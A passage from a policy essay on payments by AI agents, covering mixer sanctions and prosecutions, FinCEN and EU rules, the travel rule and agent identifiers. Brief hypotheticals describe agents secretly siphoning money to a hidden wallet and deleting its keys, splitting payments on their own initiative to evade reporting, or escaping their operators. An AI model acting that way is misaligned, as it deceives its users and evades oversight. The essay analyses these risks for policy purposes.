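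Private payments could either increase or reduce the harm from hijacked agents. They make stolen money harder to trace, but they also hide which agents hold enough to be worth robbing. Before the theft from aixbt, anyone could look up how much its wallet held. How much the loss of traceability hurts victims depends on how often they recover money by tracing it, and attempts to freeze stolen funds often come too late.

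The added risk seems greater for agents that misbehave on their own, at least if they can choose how to pay. Suppose an agent moves $5 a week to a second wallet, and its user finds out later. If the payments are on a public ledger, the user can read the second wallet's full transaction history. On a private payment system, the user can see $5 leaving each week but needs the second wallet's keys to learn where the money went next. The agent held those keys and may have deleted them.

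## Sanctions, prosecutions and bans aimed at mixers

Governments have taken three approaches to mixers. The US put one mixer's code on its sanctions list and has sent people who ran mixers to prison. The US and the EU have drawn up rules for banks and exchanges that handle mixed money. Sanctions require a person or property to block, prosecutions require a defendant, and record-keeping rules require a firm to keep the records. Developers could design a private payment system for agents with few of these targets, so court rulings on mixers that nobody seems to run are relevant to such a system.

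### Sanctions on code

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. Its main authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In May 2022 OFAC listed its first mixer, Blender.io, a business that took people's bitcoin and paid out other bitcoin. Three months later it listed Tornado Cash, a mixer in which no company holds the money.

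OFAC listed Tornado Cash as an entity, together with its website and the addresses of 37 programs, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. At least 20 of the programs were immutable, meaning nobody, including their developers, could change or remove them. In November 2022 OFAC revised the listing and added an order aimed at North Korea as a second legal ground. According to *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025), OFAC now described the entity as Tornado Cash's founders, its other developers and an online organisation known as the Tornado Cash DAO.

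OFAC said that criminals had laundered about $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion seems to be nearly all the money ever deposited there. Elliptic, a blockchain-tracing company, estimated the criminal part at about $1.5 billion.

OFAC's listing of Tornado Cash couldn't stop its programs, but it made American firms stop serving them. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses, and GitHub, a site for sharing software, took down Tornado Cash's code. Deposits fell sharply. Someone also used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who couldn't refuse it but had technically received money from a sanctioned source. OFAC said it would not prioritize such cases. Anyone who knows an AI agent's address could send it sanctioned money in the same way.

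Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in Texas. They lost at first, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what a law means, so the court interpreted "property" for itself. It concluded that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using, which nobody can do with an immutable program. The judges noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

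OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever", and the Treasury argued that this covered the programs. The court held that they were neither contracts nor services. A contract needs two parties who agree to something, and a user who deposits money in a pool is dealing only with software. A service needs human effort, so the judges considered the code a tool that someone might use to provide one. The Treasury also compared the programs to patents, which are intangible but count as property. The court rejected the comparison because nobody holds rights to these programs the way someone holds rights to a patent. The judges wrote that Congress would have to fill any gap in the law.

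This reasoning seems right for the pools themselves. It also means that developers can put a program beyond OFAC's reach by giving up control of it, as Tornado Cash's developers did in 2020. Developers who do this can no longer fix a flaw in the program or respond to a court order.

The ruling is narrower than many people in the industry hoped. Levin and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect programs that someone can still change. The court also didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, because the users had already won on other grounds. A future administration could therefore try to list the group behind a mixer rather than its code.

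OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, before the trial court had entered judgment, and the Treasury argued that this made the case moot. The users replied that nothing would then stop OFAC from listing it again. Greenbacker and colleagues suspected that the Treasury wanted to avoid a broader ruling and keep its options open. In April, the trial judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. A similar case in the Eleventh Circuit ended that summer without a decision, so Van Loon is the only appeals ruling on the question. It binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The delisting didn't cover Blender.io, the similar mixer Sinbad.io, or Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Semenov.

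### Prosecutions of people

Prosecutors need a defendant who did something illegal, but they don't need to show that code is property. Such a case was fairly straightforward against Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that took custody of its users' bitcoin. The Rage, a news site that covers financial privacy, reports that Bitcoin Fog processed close to $336 million by the government's count, including $78 million related to markets for illegal goods. In 2024, a jury convicted its operator, Roman Sterlingov, of conspiring to launder money and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, among other charges. The judge sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison.

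The dispute was mostly about whether Sterlingov operated Bitcoin Fog at all. The U.S. Department of Justice said its investigators found him by tracing bitcoin through the blockchain. His lawyers argued that this evidence was unreliable and that a court in Washington had no authority to try him. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments and upheld the conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The case shows that an open ledger can help investigators identify a mixer's operator, even if the mixer hides its customers from one another. It doesn't help answer the harder question of what happens to people who write mixing software but never hold anyone's money.

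Samourai Wallet's users kept their own keys, and the company's server combined several people's payments into one transaction so that onlookers couldn't tell whose money went where. The founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that they knew was moving criminal money. Rodriguez got five years in prison and Hill got four. Prosecutors said at least $237 million of the money was criminal. They had unusually good evidence of intent because Rodriguez had described mixing in a message as "money laundering for bitcoin".

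It is less clear that Samourai was a money transmitter. Before the founders pleaded guilty, prosecutors disclosed that FinCEN staff had told them Samourai probably wasn't one under the agency's guidance, because it never took custody of users' funds. The pleas meant that no jury or appeals court had to resolve the question.

In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, another of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or to violate sanctions on North Korea. Storm's motion asking Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction is still pending. The court has set a retrial on the other two charges for 26 April 2027.

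The central issue is whether someone can transmit money without controlling it. Storm's lawyers say no, relying on 2019 FinCEN guidance that treats a business providing an anonymising service as a money transmitter but exempts one that merely supplies anonymising software. Prosecutors cite the criminal law, which covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". They also say Storm did more than write code. He and his partners ran the website that most people used to reach the pools, hoped to profit from a token connected to the project, and kept going after they learned that North Korean hackers were among the users. Failla ruled before the trial that the law doesn't require control.

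If Storm appeals, the case will go to the Second Circuit, which recently read the money-transmitting law broadly. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* describes that case, in which a man named Goklu met an undercover agent several times to exchange cash and bitcoin, about $130,000 in all. He continued after the agent told him that the bitcoin came from selling drugs. The ruling may help the prosecutors a little, but Goklu handled the money himself, so it hardly settles what the law means for Storm.

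The Justice Department's policy has moved in Storm's favour, but its prosecutors are still pursuing him. In April 2025 the department told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers for what their users do. That August, soon after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, said the department would not approve new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money against someone whose software is truly decentralised, automates payments between users and gives nobody else custody. This gives developers some reassurance, but another administration could drop the policy, and other countries could still prosecute developers abroad. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, who also developed Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed.

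### Duties on firms that handle mixed money

A regulator that can't reach a mixer can still give orders to the exchanges where the mixer's users buy and sell their tokens, and FinCEN has twice proposed doing so.

The older proposal, FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020), concerned payments between regulated firms and self-hosted wallets. U.S. Treasury officials argued in a set of questions and answers on the plan, *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Certain Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020), that it can be very hard or impossible to determine who controls such a wallet. When a customer sent or received more than $3,000, a bank or exchange would have had to record the other party's name and physical address, according to the consulting firm K2 Integrity. Above $10,000 it would also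 have had to file a report within 15 days, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Banking and Financial Services Update* (2020), a requirement similar to the old rule for cash.

FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) relied on section 311 of the 2001 Patriot Act, which allows the Treasury to declare a type of transaction a "primary money laundering concern" and then impose extra duties on American financial institutions. The proposal would have required these institutions to report transactions of any size that they knew or suspected involved mixing with a foreign connection, and to include the customer's name and the wallet addresses.

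The main complaint about FinCEN's rule was its very broad definition of mixing. Its six categories included pooling money, but also splitting a payment into parts, using single-use addresses, swapping one token for another and helping users delay their transactions. The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, objected that this would stigmatise lawful activity, and that there is nothing suspicious about wanting as much privacy as a bank customer has. a16z crypto, an investment firm's cryptocurrency arm, argued that the rule would push activity away from regulated American firms and leave police with less evidence in the long run. Both make money from this industry, so they had an interest in fewer rules, but they were right that the definition was too broad.

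The rule proposed in 2020 would have covered almost no agent payments, because most are for a few cents and an agent's wallet may never hold $3,000. The 2023 proposal could have covered many. Wang's AESP, for example, uses two of the six techniques that proposal listed, single-use addresses and delayed transfers. An exchange that received $14.08 in change from such an agent might have had to report the agent's owner to the government.

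On 5 October 2026 FinCEN (2026) withdrew both proposals. Its announcement gives little explanation beyond mentioning the comments it had received, the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and an effort to make rules for digital assets "fit-for-purpose". FinCEN doesn't say that mixers have become less dangerous or that either rule would have failed. In November it also withdrew a proposal to extend the travel rule.

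Exchanges keep their existing duties, and stablecoin issuers are about to get new ones. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law on stablecoins, treats issuers as financial institutions. FinCEN and OFAC proposed the detailed rules in April 2026 and took comments until June, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Issuers would need a sanctions programme with senior managers' backing, risk assessments, internal controls, audits and training. Mayer Brown's *Stable Rules for Stablecoins* (2026) notes that federal law has never explicitly required any group of Americans to have such a programme, although everyone has to obey the sanctions.

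### The EU's ban

The EU is going in the other direction. From 10 July 2027, Article 79 of its new anti-money-laundering law, Regulation 2024/1624, will forbid banks, other financial firms and crypto service providers from keeping anonymous accounts, including anonymous crypto accounts. It will also forbid accounts that let customers hide their transactions, for example with "anonymity-enhancing coins". These are crypto-assets with built-in features that make transfers anonymous, either always or when the user chooses. Zcash seems to qualify, since its users can choose between public and private payments.

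The ban doesn't make it a crime to own such coins or to write software for them. The law's preamble exempts people who supply hardware, software or self-hosted wallets but have no access to or control over the wallets. A European could still run an agent with a self-hosted wallet and pay through a shielded pool. Getting money in and out would be harder, because exchanges could not offer accounts in private coins. The user would have to buy an ordinary token such as USDC, move it to the agent's wallet and put it into a pool from there.

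Companies that host agents probably face more risk. A company that holds the keys to its customers' crypto wallets as a business may well count as a crypto service provider, in which case it could not offer them accounts that hide payments. The wording of Article 79 might even restrict GNU Taler, whose issuer knows its customers but can't link them to sellers. I expect regulators to be more favourable to Taler than to anonymous accounts because it makes sellers' income visible, but Article 79 makes no such distinction.

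### What deterrence achieves, and who pays for it

The case for acting against mixers is that launderers need many other users to hide among. When lawful Americans left Tornado Cash, its remaining users, including criminals, lost some of their cover. Prosecutions may also deter future mixer operators like Sterlingov, who would risk arrest whenever they travelled.

But North Korea's hackers have adapted by switching mixers. After OFAC listed Blender.io, they used Sinbad.io, which investigators believe was the same business under a new name. American and European police seized Sinbad's website in November 2023. By March 2024 the hackers were using Tornado Cash again, according to Elliptic, although it was still on the sanctions list. Police couldn't close Tornado Cash's pools the way they could close a business, and the people who obeyed the listing were mostly those with nothing to hide from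 the police.

The US Treasury now accepts part of the argument for those users. In its March 2026 report to Congress, it wrote that as consumers make more payments with digital assets, they may want mixers to keep their spending habits private. A user whose agent buys things on a public ledger is in a very similar situation. Bitcoin Magazine's *U.S. Treasury Recognizes Legitimate Uses for Crypto Mixers* describes the report as a change in the government's approach, but also covers a proposal for stricter enforcement, a "hold law" that would let financial institutions temporarily freeze suspicious assets without liability. Such a law might have helped the New York prosecutors who wanted Circle to freeze tokens without a court order.

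Software authors also complain that, while a bank can close a bad customer's account, the author of an immutable program can't exclude anyone and may learn about a theft from the news. Punishing somebody for writing code that others later misuse seems harsh, though less so if they also ran the website, earned money from the traffic and knew who was using it. The prosecutions so far have involved that additional conduct, at least as prosecutors describe it, but developers can't be sure what is legal until a higher court rules on Storm's case or a similar one.

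On the whole, I think the evidence supports prosecuting people who hold the money and seek out criminal customers more than it supports sanctioning code. Neither approach has stopped a determined state from laundering what it steals.

### A private payment system that nobody runs

Suppose developers publish a shielded pool for agents, delete the keys that would let them change it, and move on. Thousands of agents use it to pay sellers in USDC, and the relayers change over time. An investigator then finds that a sanctioned hacking group has also been using the pool. Here is roughly who could be reached in the US.

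| Participant | Sanctions listing | Criminal charge | Duty to keep records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pool's code | Not under Van Loon | No | No |
| Its authors | If they are foreign and meet the grounds in a sanctions order | Unsettled; depends on what they did and knew | Probably none if they only wrote software |
| A relayer | As for authors | Possible if it knew whose money it was moving | Unclear, since it never controls the money |
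| The stablecoin issuer | Has to enforce the list | If it deliberately helps | Yes |
| An exchange | Has to enforce the list | If it deliberately helps | Yes |
| A company hosting agents | Has to obey the list | If it knew of the crime | Probably, if it holds keys or pools money |
| The agent's user | Has to obey the list | If they knew of the crime | Generally none |

If the authors really had moved on, they would be in a better position than Storm, because they would have no website, token or continuing income for prosecutors to point to. Congress has also shown some sympathy for developers like them. The GENIUS Act's definition of a digital asset service provider excludes people who develop ledger protocols or software that lets users hold their own assets. But that definition applies only to that Act, so it is no defence to a charge under the money-transmitting law.

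Many private systems have somebody in charge. Taler has an issuer, TACEO's version of x402 has three operators, and A402 has a vault with an owner. Any of them could receive a subpoena or a visit from the police. A402's vault takes deposits like a custodial mixer, but its hardware is supposed to prevent the owner from seeing the records that a custodial mixer has to keep.

The agent doesn't appear in the table because no court could convict it, and it probably isn't a "person" that OFAC can list. OFAC can list a wallet address that belongs to a sanctioned person, and the tokens at that address are property even on the Fifth Circuit's strict reading, because whoever has the key can stop others from using them. If an agent has escaped its operator and controls its own wallet, it is unclear who owns the tokens, and OFAC would still have to show that a foreign country or national had an interest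 in them.

The court in Van Loon said that a service requires human effort. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent running a mixer, for example by operating relayers and looking for customers, provides no service even if it does everything Sterlingov did. I doubt a court would go that far while a person can still switch the agent off. That person has control that nobody had over Tornado Cash's pools, and would look much like the owner of a business with an automated employee.

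Agents also make it harder to prove what anyone knew. Suppose an American user tells an agent to keep its purchases secret from competitors, and the agent picks a service that belongs to a sanctioned group. A prosecutor would have to show that the user knew this or deliberately avoided finding out, and the instruction to the agent wouldn't prove either. OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. The maximum is more than $370,000 per violation, even for a five-cent payment in theory. OFAC considers the circumstances and would be very unlikely to seek the maximum in such a case, but the user still has a good reason to make the agent check addresses before it pays.

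Circle, the issuer of USDC, is the easiest participant to reach, because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC. The pool's developers can delete their keys, but Circle can still freeze the funds. Freezing the whole pool would punish thousands of innocent users, and after Van Loon the law probably doesn't require it. Circle would rather freeze only the hackers' share. It can do that before they deposit the money or after they withdraw it, if it can recognise their addresses, but it can't tell which part is theirs while the money is in the pool.

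## The travel rule and very small payments

Sanctions law requires Circle and the exchanges to refuse certain people. Financial firms must also follow the travel rule, which makes them tell one another whose money they are moving, so that an investigator who starts at one end of a transfer can find the person at the other. The rule was designed for wire transfers and poorly suits an agent that pays five cents from its own wallet.

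### What has to travel

In the US there are really two rules, both from January 1995. The Recordkeeping Rule makes banks and other financial firms collect and keep information about transfers of $3,000 or more, and the Travel Rule makes them send it to the next firm in the chain. The legal text, in BankersOnline's *Sec. 1010.410 Records to be made and retained by financial institutions*, lists what the payer's firm must send:

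- the payer's name, address and account number
- the amount and date
- the identity of the payee's firm
- its own name and address, or an identifying number

The payer's firm sends the payee's name, address and account number only if the payer supplied them. Any intermediary firm passes on whatever it received. The required information does not include what the payment was for or whether a person or a program ordered it.

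The travel rule's $3,000 threshold applies to each transfer separately. For cash, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires a bank to add up a customer's deposits in a day if it knows about the separate deposits. The travel rule has no such provision. It also exempts payments through point-of-sale systems, so buying a $4,000 sofa with a debit card in a shop doesn't trigger it.

The EU's travel rule for crypto, Regulation 2023/1113, has applied since the end of 2024 and has no minimum amount. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that sets global anti-money-laundering standards and assesses how well countries meet them, lets countries relax the requirements for crypto transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. In June 2025 FATF revised its general standard for payments, and countries have until the end of 2030 to adopt the changes.

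| | US | EU, for crypto | FATF, for crypto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From what amount | $3,000 | Any amount | Any amount, but less information below 1,000 |
| About the payer | Name, address, account number | Name, wallet address or account number, and either postal address and identity numbers or date and place of birth | Name and wallet address; from 1,000 also an address, identity number or birth details |
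| About the payee | Whatever the payer supplied | Name, wallet address or account number | Name and wallet address |
| Exchange to or from a self-hosted wallet | The exchange keeps records, but has no other firm to inform | The exchange collects the same details from its customer, and above €1,000 checks whether the wallet is the customer's own | The exchange collects the details from its customer |
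| One self-hosted wallet to another, with no firm involved | No duty | No duty | No duty |

### The plan for a $250 threshold

In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the US threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad. FinCEN's *Agencies Invite Comment on Proposed Rule under Bank Secrecy Act* notes that the domestic threshold would have stayed at $3,000. The proposal would also have stated in the rules that "money" includes cryptocurrency, a view FinCEN had already taken in its 2019 guidance, which still applies.

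The agencies argued in the Federal Register (2020) that terrorists and drug traffickers were using small cross-border transfers. *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that recommends shares in a remittance company, gives the figures behind this argument. FinCEN had reviewed about 2,000 suspicious activity reports on possible terrorist financing that money transmitters filed between 2016 and 2019. The reports covered 1.29 million transfers. The median transfer was about $255, and about 99% of the transfers began or ended outside the US. In a smaller set of reports on possible fentanyl trafficking, the median was about $283.

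These figures show that many transfers firms consider suspicious fall below a $3,000 threshold. They don't show that small transfers are more suspicious than others, because many honest remittances are the same size. The World Bank uses $200 as its standard amount when it compares the prices of sending money home. Firms had also reported all these transfers under the existing rules, which require a US money transmitter to report suspicious activity once it adds up to $2,000, even if every payment is small. The average report covered about 645 transfers. A lower threshold would still have helped investigators find out who was at the other end of each transfer.

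The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters warned that the cost would fall on small institutions and that people who send money home would switch to channels with less oversight. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020) reports that the American Bankers Association asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal. The agencies estimated that firms would spend another 3.3 million hours a year on compliance, at a cost of about $80 million, not counting any new technology. Other commenters wanted a higher threshold, since $3,000 in 1995 is worth about $6,600 today.

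Coin Center, a think tank that defends cryptocurrency users, objected on privacy grounds. Its researcher Jason Somensatto argued that a $250 threshold would put many ordinary people's everyday transactions under surveillance, and that the agencies had never seriously considered this loss of privacy, according to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026). The European Parliament, however, argued against any minimum when it negotiated the EU's rule, because people could easily split crypto transfers to stay below it.

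The agencies announced the withdrawal on 6 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Wynn (2026), in *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal*, they withdrew it because more than five years had passed, the crypto industry had changed, and they wanted new public comments. Gayed adds that they wanted any future change to fit the GENIUS Act. None of these reasons is a finding that small transfers are harmless. Wynn mistakenly writes that the agencies rescinded the travel rule itself, but the $3,000 threshold remains in force.

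For agents the outcome made almost no difference. A threshold of $250 would still have been about 940 times the average x402 payment.

### Why thresholds miss agents

Hodge's totals for x402 give an average payment of about 26.5 cents, so about 11,300 payments add up to $3,000. An agent making one payment a second would reach that total in a little over three hours. This wouldn't trigger the US rule, which doesn't add payments together. At the same rate, the agent could spend about $8.4 million in a year without making a payment that the rule covers.

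Firms could count payments instead. For example, an exchange that manages agents' wallets might flag any wallet that makes more than 50 payments in a day, which would be unusual for a person. Nansen lets each wallet make 60 requests a minute, so an agent doing ordinary work could be flagged in its first minute, and again the next day. If an employee needs ten minutes to check each flag, at the $24 an hour that the agencies assumed in 2020, each check costs $4, while the payment that triggered it was probably worth about 25 cents.

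The exchange could raise the limit to 10,000 payments a day. That would stop most of the false alarms, but a thief with ten wallets could then make 100,000 a day without setting off an alarm. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a summary of a meeting of lawyers, academics and industry, describes the same difficulty in fraud detection. Existing systems treat automated behaviour as a warning sign, but it is normal for agents doing legitimate business. The participants knew of no satisfactory solution.

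Alarms would probably work better if they combined several clues. If an agent has bought medical articles for months and suddenly sends its whole balance to a new address, the transfer is worth checking, even if the balance is only $14. But Hodge points out that controls such as a confirmation step or a review queue depend on a person approving each payment. With x402, the payment has usually gone through before anyone checks it.

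### When splitting a payment is a crime

If thresholds apply to single payments, people have a reason to split large ones. US law calls this structuring and punishes it with up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal. The best-known form is depositing $9,000 in cash twice to avoid the report on deposits above $10,000, but the law also covers splitting transfers to avoid the $3,000 Recordkeeping Rule. Since 1994, prosecutors haven't had to prove that the defendant knew splitting was a crime, but they must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the requirement.

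Purpose is what separates structuring from paying per use. Consider an agent whose wallet is at an exchange:

| What happens | Structuring? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent buys 15,000 queries at 20 cents each, $3,000 in all, because the seller charges per query | No |
| A user owes $9,000 for a dataset and tells the agent to send four payments of $2,250 so that the exchange won't record them | Yes |
| The user agrees to pay the same $9,000 in four instalments because money is tight | No |
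| The agent splits the $9,000 on its own initiative, after reading that larger transfers require extra paperwork | Unclear |

The second and third users leave identical entries on the ledger, so an investigator needs evidence of why they split the payment. That evidence may be easier to find when they use agents. A person who structures cash deposits seldom writes down the reason, but someone who uses an agent has to give it instructions, and "keep each transfer under $3,000" would be damaging evidence in a log.

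The last case is harder because the offence depends on a person's purpose. A user who didn't know about the split had no purpose of evading anything, and no court can convict the agent. If the user finds out and lets it continue, their legal position is much worse. A developer who trained or instructed agents to split payments to avoid paperwork might also be liable for helping customers to structure.

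The crime also requires a transaction with a financial institution. When one self-hosted wallet pays another without one, there is no record to evade, so splitting the payment has no legal advantage. It therefore matters a great deal whether the facilitator counts as a financial institution.

### Who would owe the duty

Suppose the investor's agent buys a $4,000 dataset instead of a five-cent query. The agent and the seller both use self-hosted wallets, and a facilitator submits the payment. The amount is above the US threshold, so if the travel rule applied, somebody would have to record the names and pass them on.

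The US travel rule covers only financial institutions. The facilitator is the obvious candidate because it receives a signed instruction to pay and sends it on, but it counts as a financial institution only if it is a money transmitter, which means accepting money from one person and sending it to another. FinCEN's 2019 guidance on wallets lists four factors: who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the money. Three of these suggest that the facilitator isn't a money transmitter, since it doesn't own, store or control the USDC. The other may count against it, because the agent deals with the blockchain through the facilitator.

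The facilitator's power to refuse payments complicates this, but the guidance covers a fairly similar case, in which a company holds one of the two keys a customer needs to make a payment. The company can block a payment by not signing, but it can't spend the money alone, and FinCEN doesn't treat it as a money transmitter if that is all it does. By this reasoning, an ordinary x402 facilitator probably isn't one either, though FinCEN doesn't seem to have addressed x402 facilitators specifically. A facilitator that held customers' money between purchases would be more likely to count as a money transmitter.

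The answer could be different in the EU. Its main crypto law regulates firms that transfer crypto-assets from one address to another on behalf of clients, which roughly describes what a facilitator does for a seller. The law's preamble exempts those who only help confirm transactions on a blockchain, and a facilitator could argue that it is closer to them. The question matters more than in the US because the EU's travel rule has no minimum amount. A facilitator covered by the rule would need the payer's name even for a five-cent query, and x402 doesn't require one. Sellers who receive x402 payments directly into an account at a European exchange already have this problem, because the exchange must collect each payer's details from the seller, who doesn't know them.

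The stablecoin issuer is the next candidate. Sidley explains that under FinCEN's interpretations many issuers are already money transmitters, which must keep records of transfers. These duties make sense when an issuer sends tokens for a customer. In the dataset purchase, Circle's program on the blockchain moves the USDC, but Circle doesn't accept an order from anyone, and neither party has to be its customer. A June 2026 proposal in the Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), would require issuers to identify their customers, but that wouldn't by itself give Circle the name of someone who got USDC from a stranger.

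Congress could go further and make issuers identify everyone who holds their tokens. This would be the most effective option, because an issuer can freeze tokens at any address and could refuse to move them between people it hasn't identified. It would also be the most intrusive. Coin Center's *Treasury's GENIUS report is encouraging* warns that if stablecoins stay on public blockchains, making issuers collect and keep identities risks "a total financial panopticon". The phrase is strong, but the concern is reasonable, because anyone who obtained the issuer's list of names, by court order or by hacking, could match it to the ledger and read years of each person's payments.

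A wallet provider that only publishes software has no obligations under the 2019 guidance, because its users control the money. A company that holds the keys and pays on customers' behalf is probably a money transmitter and would have to record the $4,000 payment, but there is no such company in this example.

So in the US, probably nobody would owe the duty. This is mostly deliberate, since FATF's standard puts duties on intermediaries and the EU's regulation expressly excludes transfers between two people that don't involve a crypto firm. But lawmakers had in mind people who occasionally pay each other directly, not a market in which software makes such payments millions of times a month.

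Some participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable thought British law already had a suitable category for agents that pay for users, because the UK regulates firms that start payments from other people's bank accounts. They argued that the operator of such an agent must have this kind of licence or work through a firm that has one. The category concerns payment accounts, so it would fit an agent that pays from a bank account much better than one that uses a self-hosted wallet. The UK Treasury has indicated that its coming payments law will deal with agents. Participants also worried that if regulators can reach only banks and similar firms, those firms will carry the whole burden and the companies behind the protocols will carry none.

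### Naming every payment or adding them up

To close the gap, lawmakers could require a name with each payment, as the EU does for payments between crypto firms, or totals for each operator.

A company that hosts agents for 4,000 customers, each making 50 payments a day through them, would handle 200,000 payments a day, worth about $53,000 in total at the average x402 payment size. If each payment had to carry a name, the sellers' payment firms would receive 200,000 personal records a day. If the sellers also got the names, new addresses and shielded pools would no longer protect users from them, because the travel site could recognise the owner of the heart-monitor company by name.

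These records would be of some use to an investigator, because even a small payment can matter a lot. If someone pays $5 for stolen passwords, a name attached to the payment leads straight to a suspect. But as with an exchange's records, the name would only be the account holder's. If the hosting company pays from its own account, all 200,000 records might carry the company's name.

Under the alternative, the company would identify each customer once and keep its own log of every payment. It would pass on only totals, perhaps by customer and month, and open the log to investigators who had a legal basis to ask about a particular seller. Existing law has elements of this approach. US money transmitters add up small payments when they report suspicious activity, and the EU's regulation lets a firm send the details once for a whole batch of transfers from the same payer.

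Totals would reveal structuring better than a rule applied to one payment at a time, but they would not reveal the $5 payment for passwords. To find that payment, investigators would have to start with the seller's address and ask each hosting company whether any of its customers had paid it. This is slower than reading a name off the transfer. It also relies on each company to keep its log honestly, and investigators can check the log against a public ledger only for the wallets they know about.

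For payments of a few cents, aggregating them seems better than attaching names to each one. It gives investigators most of the same information and gives strangers far less personal data. The case for attaching names gets stronger as the amounts rise, and the existing rule seems proportionate for a $4,000 dataset.

Aggregation works only if someone knows which wallets belong to the same operator. A program can create thousands of wallets in seconds, so an operator that wanted to stay below a monthly total could spread its payments across them or across several hosting companies. If the wallets are self-hosted, there may be no company to add up the payments. The exchange that sold the user USDC could add up the user's deposits to agents' wallets, which would give a rough limit on what the agents can spend. But that total would leave out any money the agents earn themselves.

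## Identifiers for AI agents

An agent ID is an identifier attached to an agent, with information about the agent and those responsible for it. It could show which wallets belong to the same operator. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an ID should link the operator, the model version, the agent's authority over a wallet, the tasks it may do and evidence of its past behaviour. One ID can hardly do all of this well, because these facts change at different times and different people can vouch for each of them.

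### What an ID can name

Suppose the heart-monitor company's agent pays the law service 50 cents. An ID could name the model that chose the purchase, the running instance of that model, the operator, the user, or the authority the owner gave the agent. The wallet's signature alone doesn't prove any of these.

Linking any of these identifiers to the payment takes two more signatures. An issuer signs a statement such as "the holder of key K works for this company until Friday", and the agent uses K to sign the payment details, including the payment's one-time random number. The issuer's signature prevents others from making up the statement, and the agent's prevents anyone who has seen the statement from attaching it to a different agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this second attack instance spoofing. The signed transfer in x402 has no field for an ID, so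 the agent would send the statement with its web request, and the statement need not appear on the public ledger.

The law service also has to trust the issuer. A hosting company can state which model and instance it is running, and trusted hardware of the kind A402 uses could support that claim. A bank or a company register can confirm who the user or operator is, but only the user can say what the agent may do.

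Chan and colleagues want IDs for instances, which are roughly single chat sessions, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one. But people can copy or change an agent, or steal its key.

| What the ID names | If someone copies the agent | If someone updates the agent | If someone steals the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The ID fits every copy and can't tell them apart | The ID is wrong until the issuer changes it | The thief can pass off another model as this one |
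| Instance | Each copy needs its own ID | Past behaviour may no longer be a guide | The thief's payments look like the agent's |
| Operator or user | Still right if the same people are in charge | Still right | An innocent party looks responsible |
| Delegated authority | Each copy may try to use the whole allowance | Still valid, perhaps unwisely | The thief can use the authority until it expires or the user cancels it |

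Chan and colleagues suggest that a session keeps its ID when a user saves and reloads it, since its earlier incidents still matter. If the user splits a session into two branches, each branch gets a new ID linked to the original, as does a model that someone has trained further. The host can do this only for copies it knows about, and a user who pastes an old conversation into a new session gets a clean record. If someone runs the agent on their own computer and copies it together with its key, both copies produce valid signatures, and no seller can tell them apart.

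### Who issues the ID and who checks it

Hosting companies could issue IDs fairly easily, because they know when a customer starts an agent. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates helpers at several hosting companies. Each helper's ID links back to the original agent. The phone company records the IDs, victims complain, and the police follow the links to the user, using a warrant for the hosts' logs if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also run the agents without a hosting company.

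An instance's ID doesn't have to contain anyone's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats confirming who a person or company is and linking them to the agent as a separate step, much as a registry links a license plate to a driver. A seller doesn't need to learn the name, because an intermediary could keep it and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

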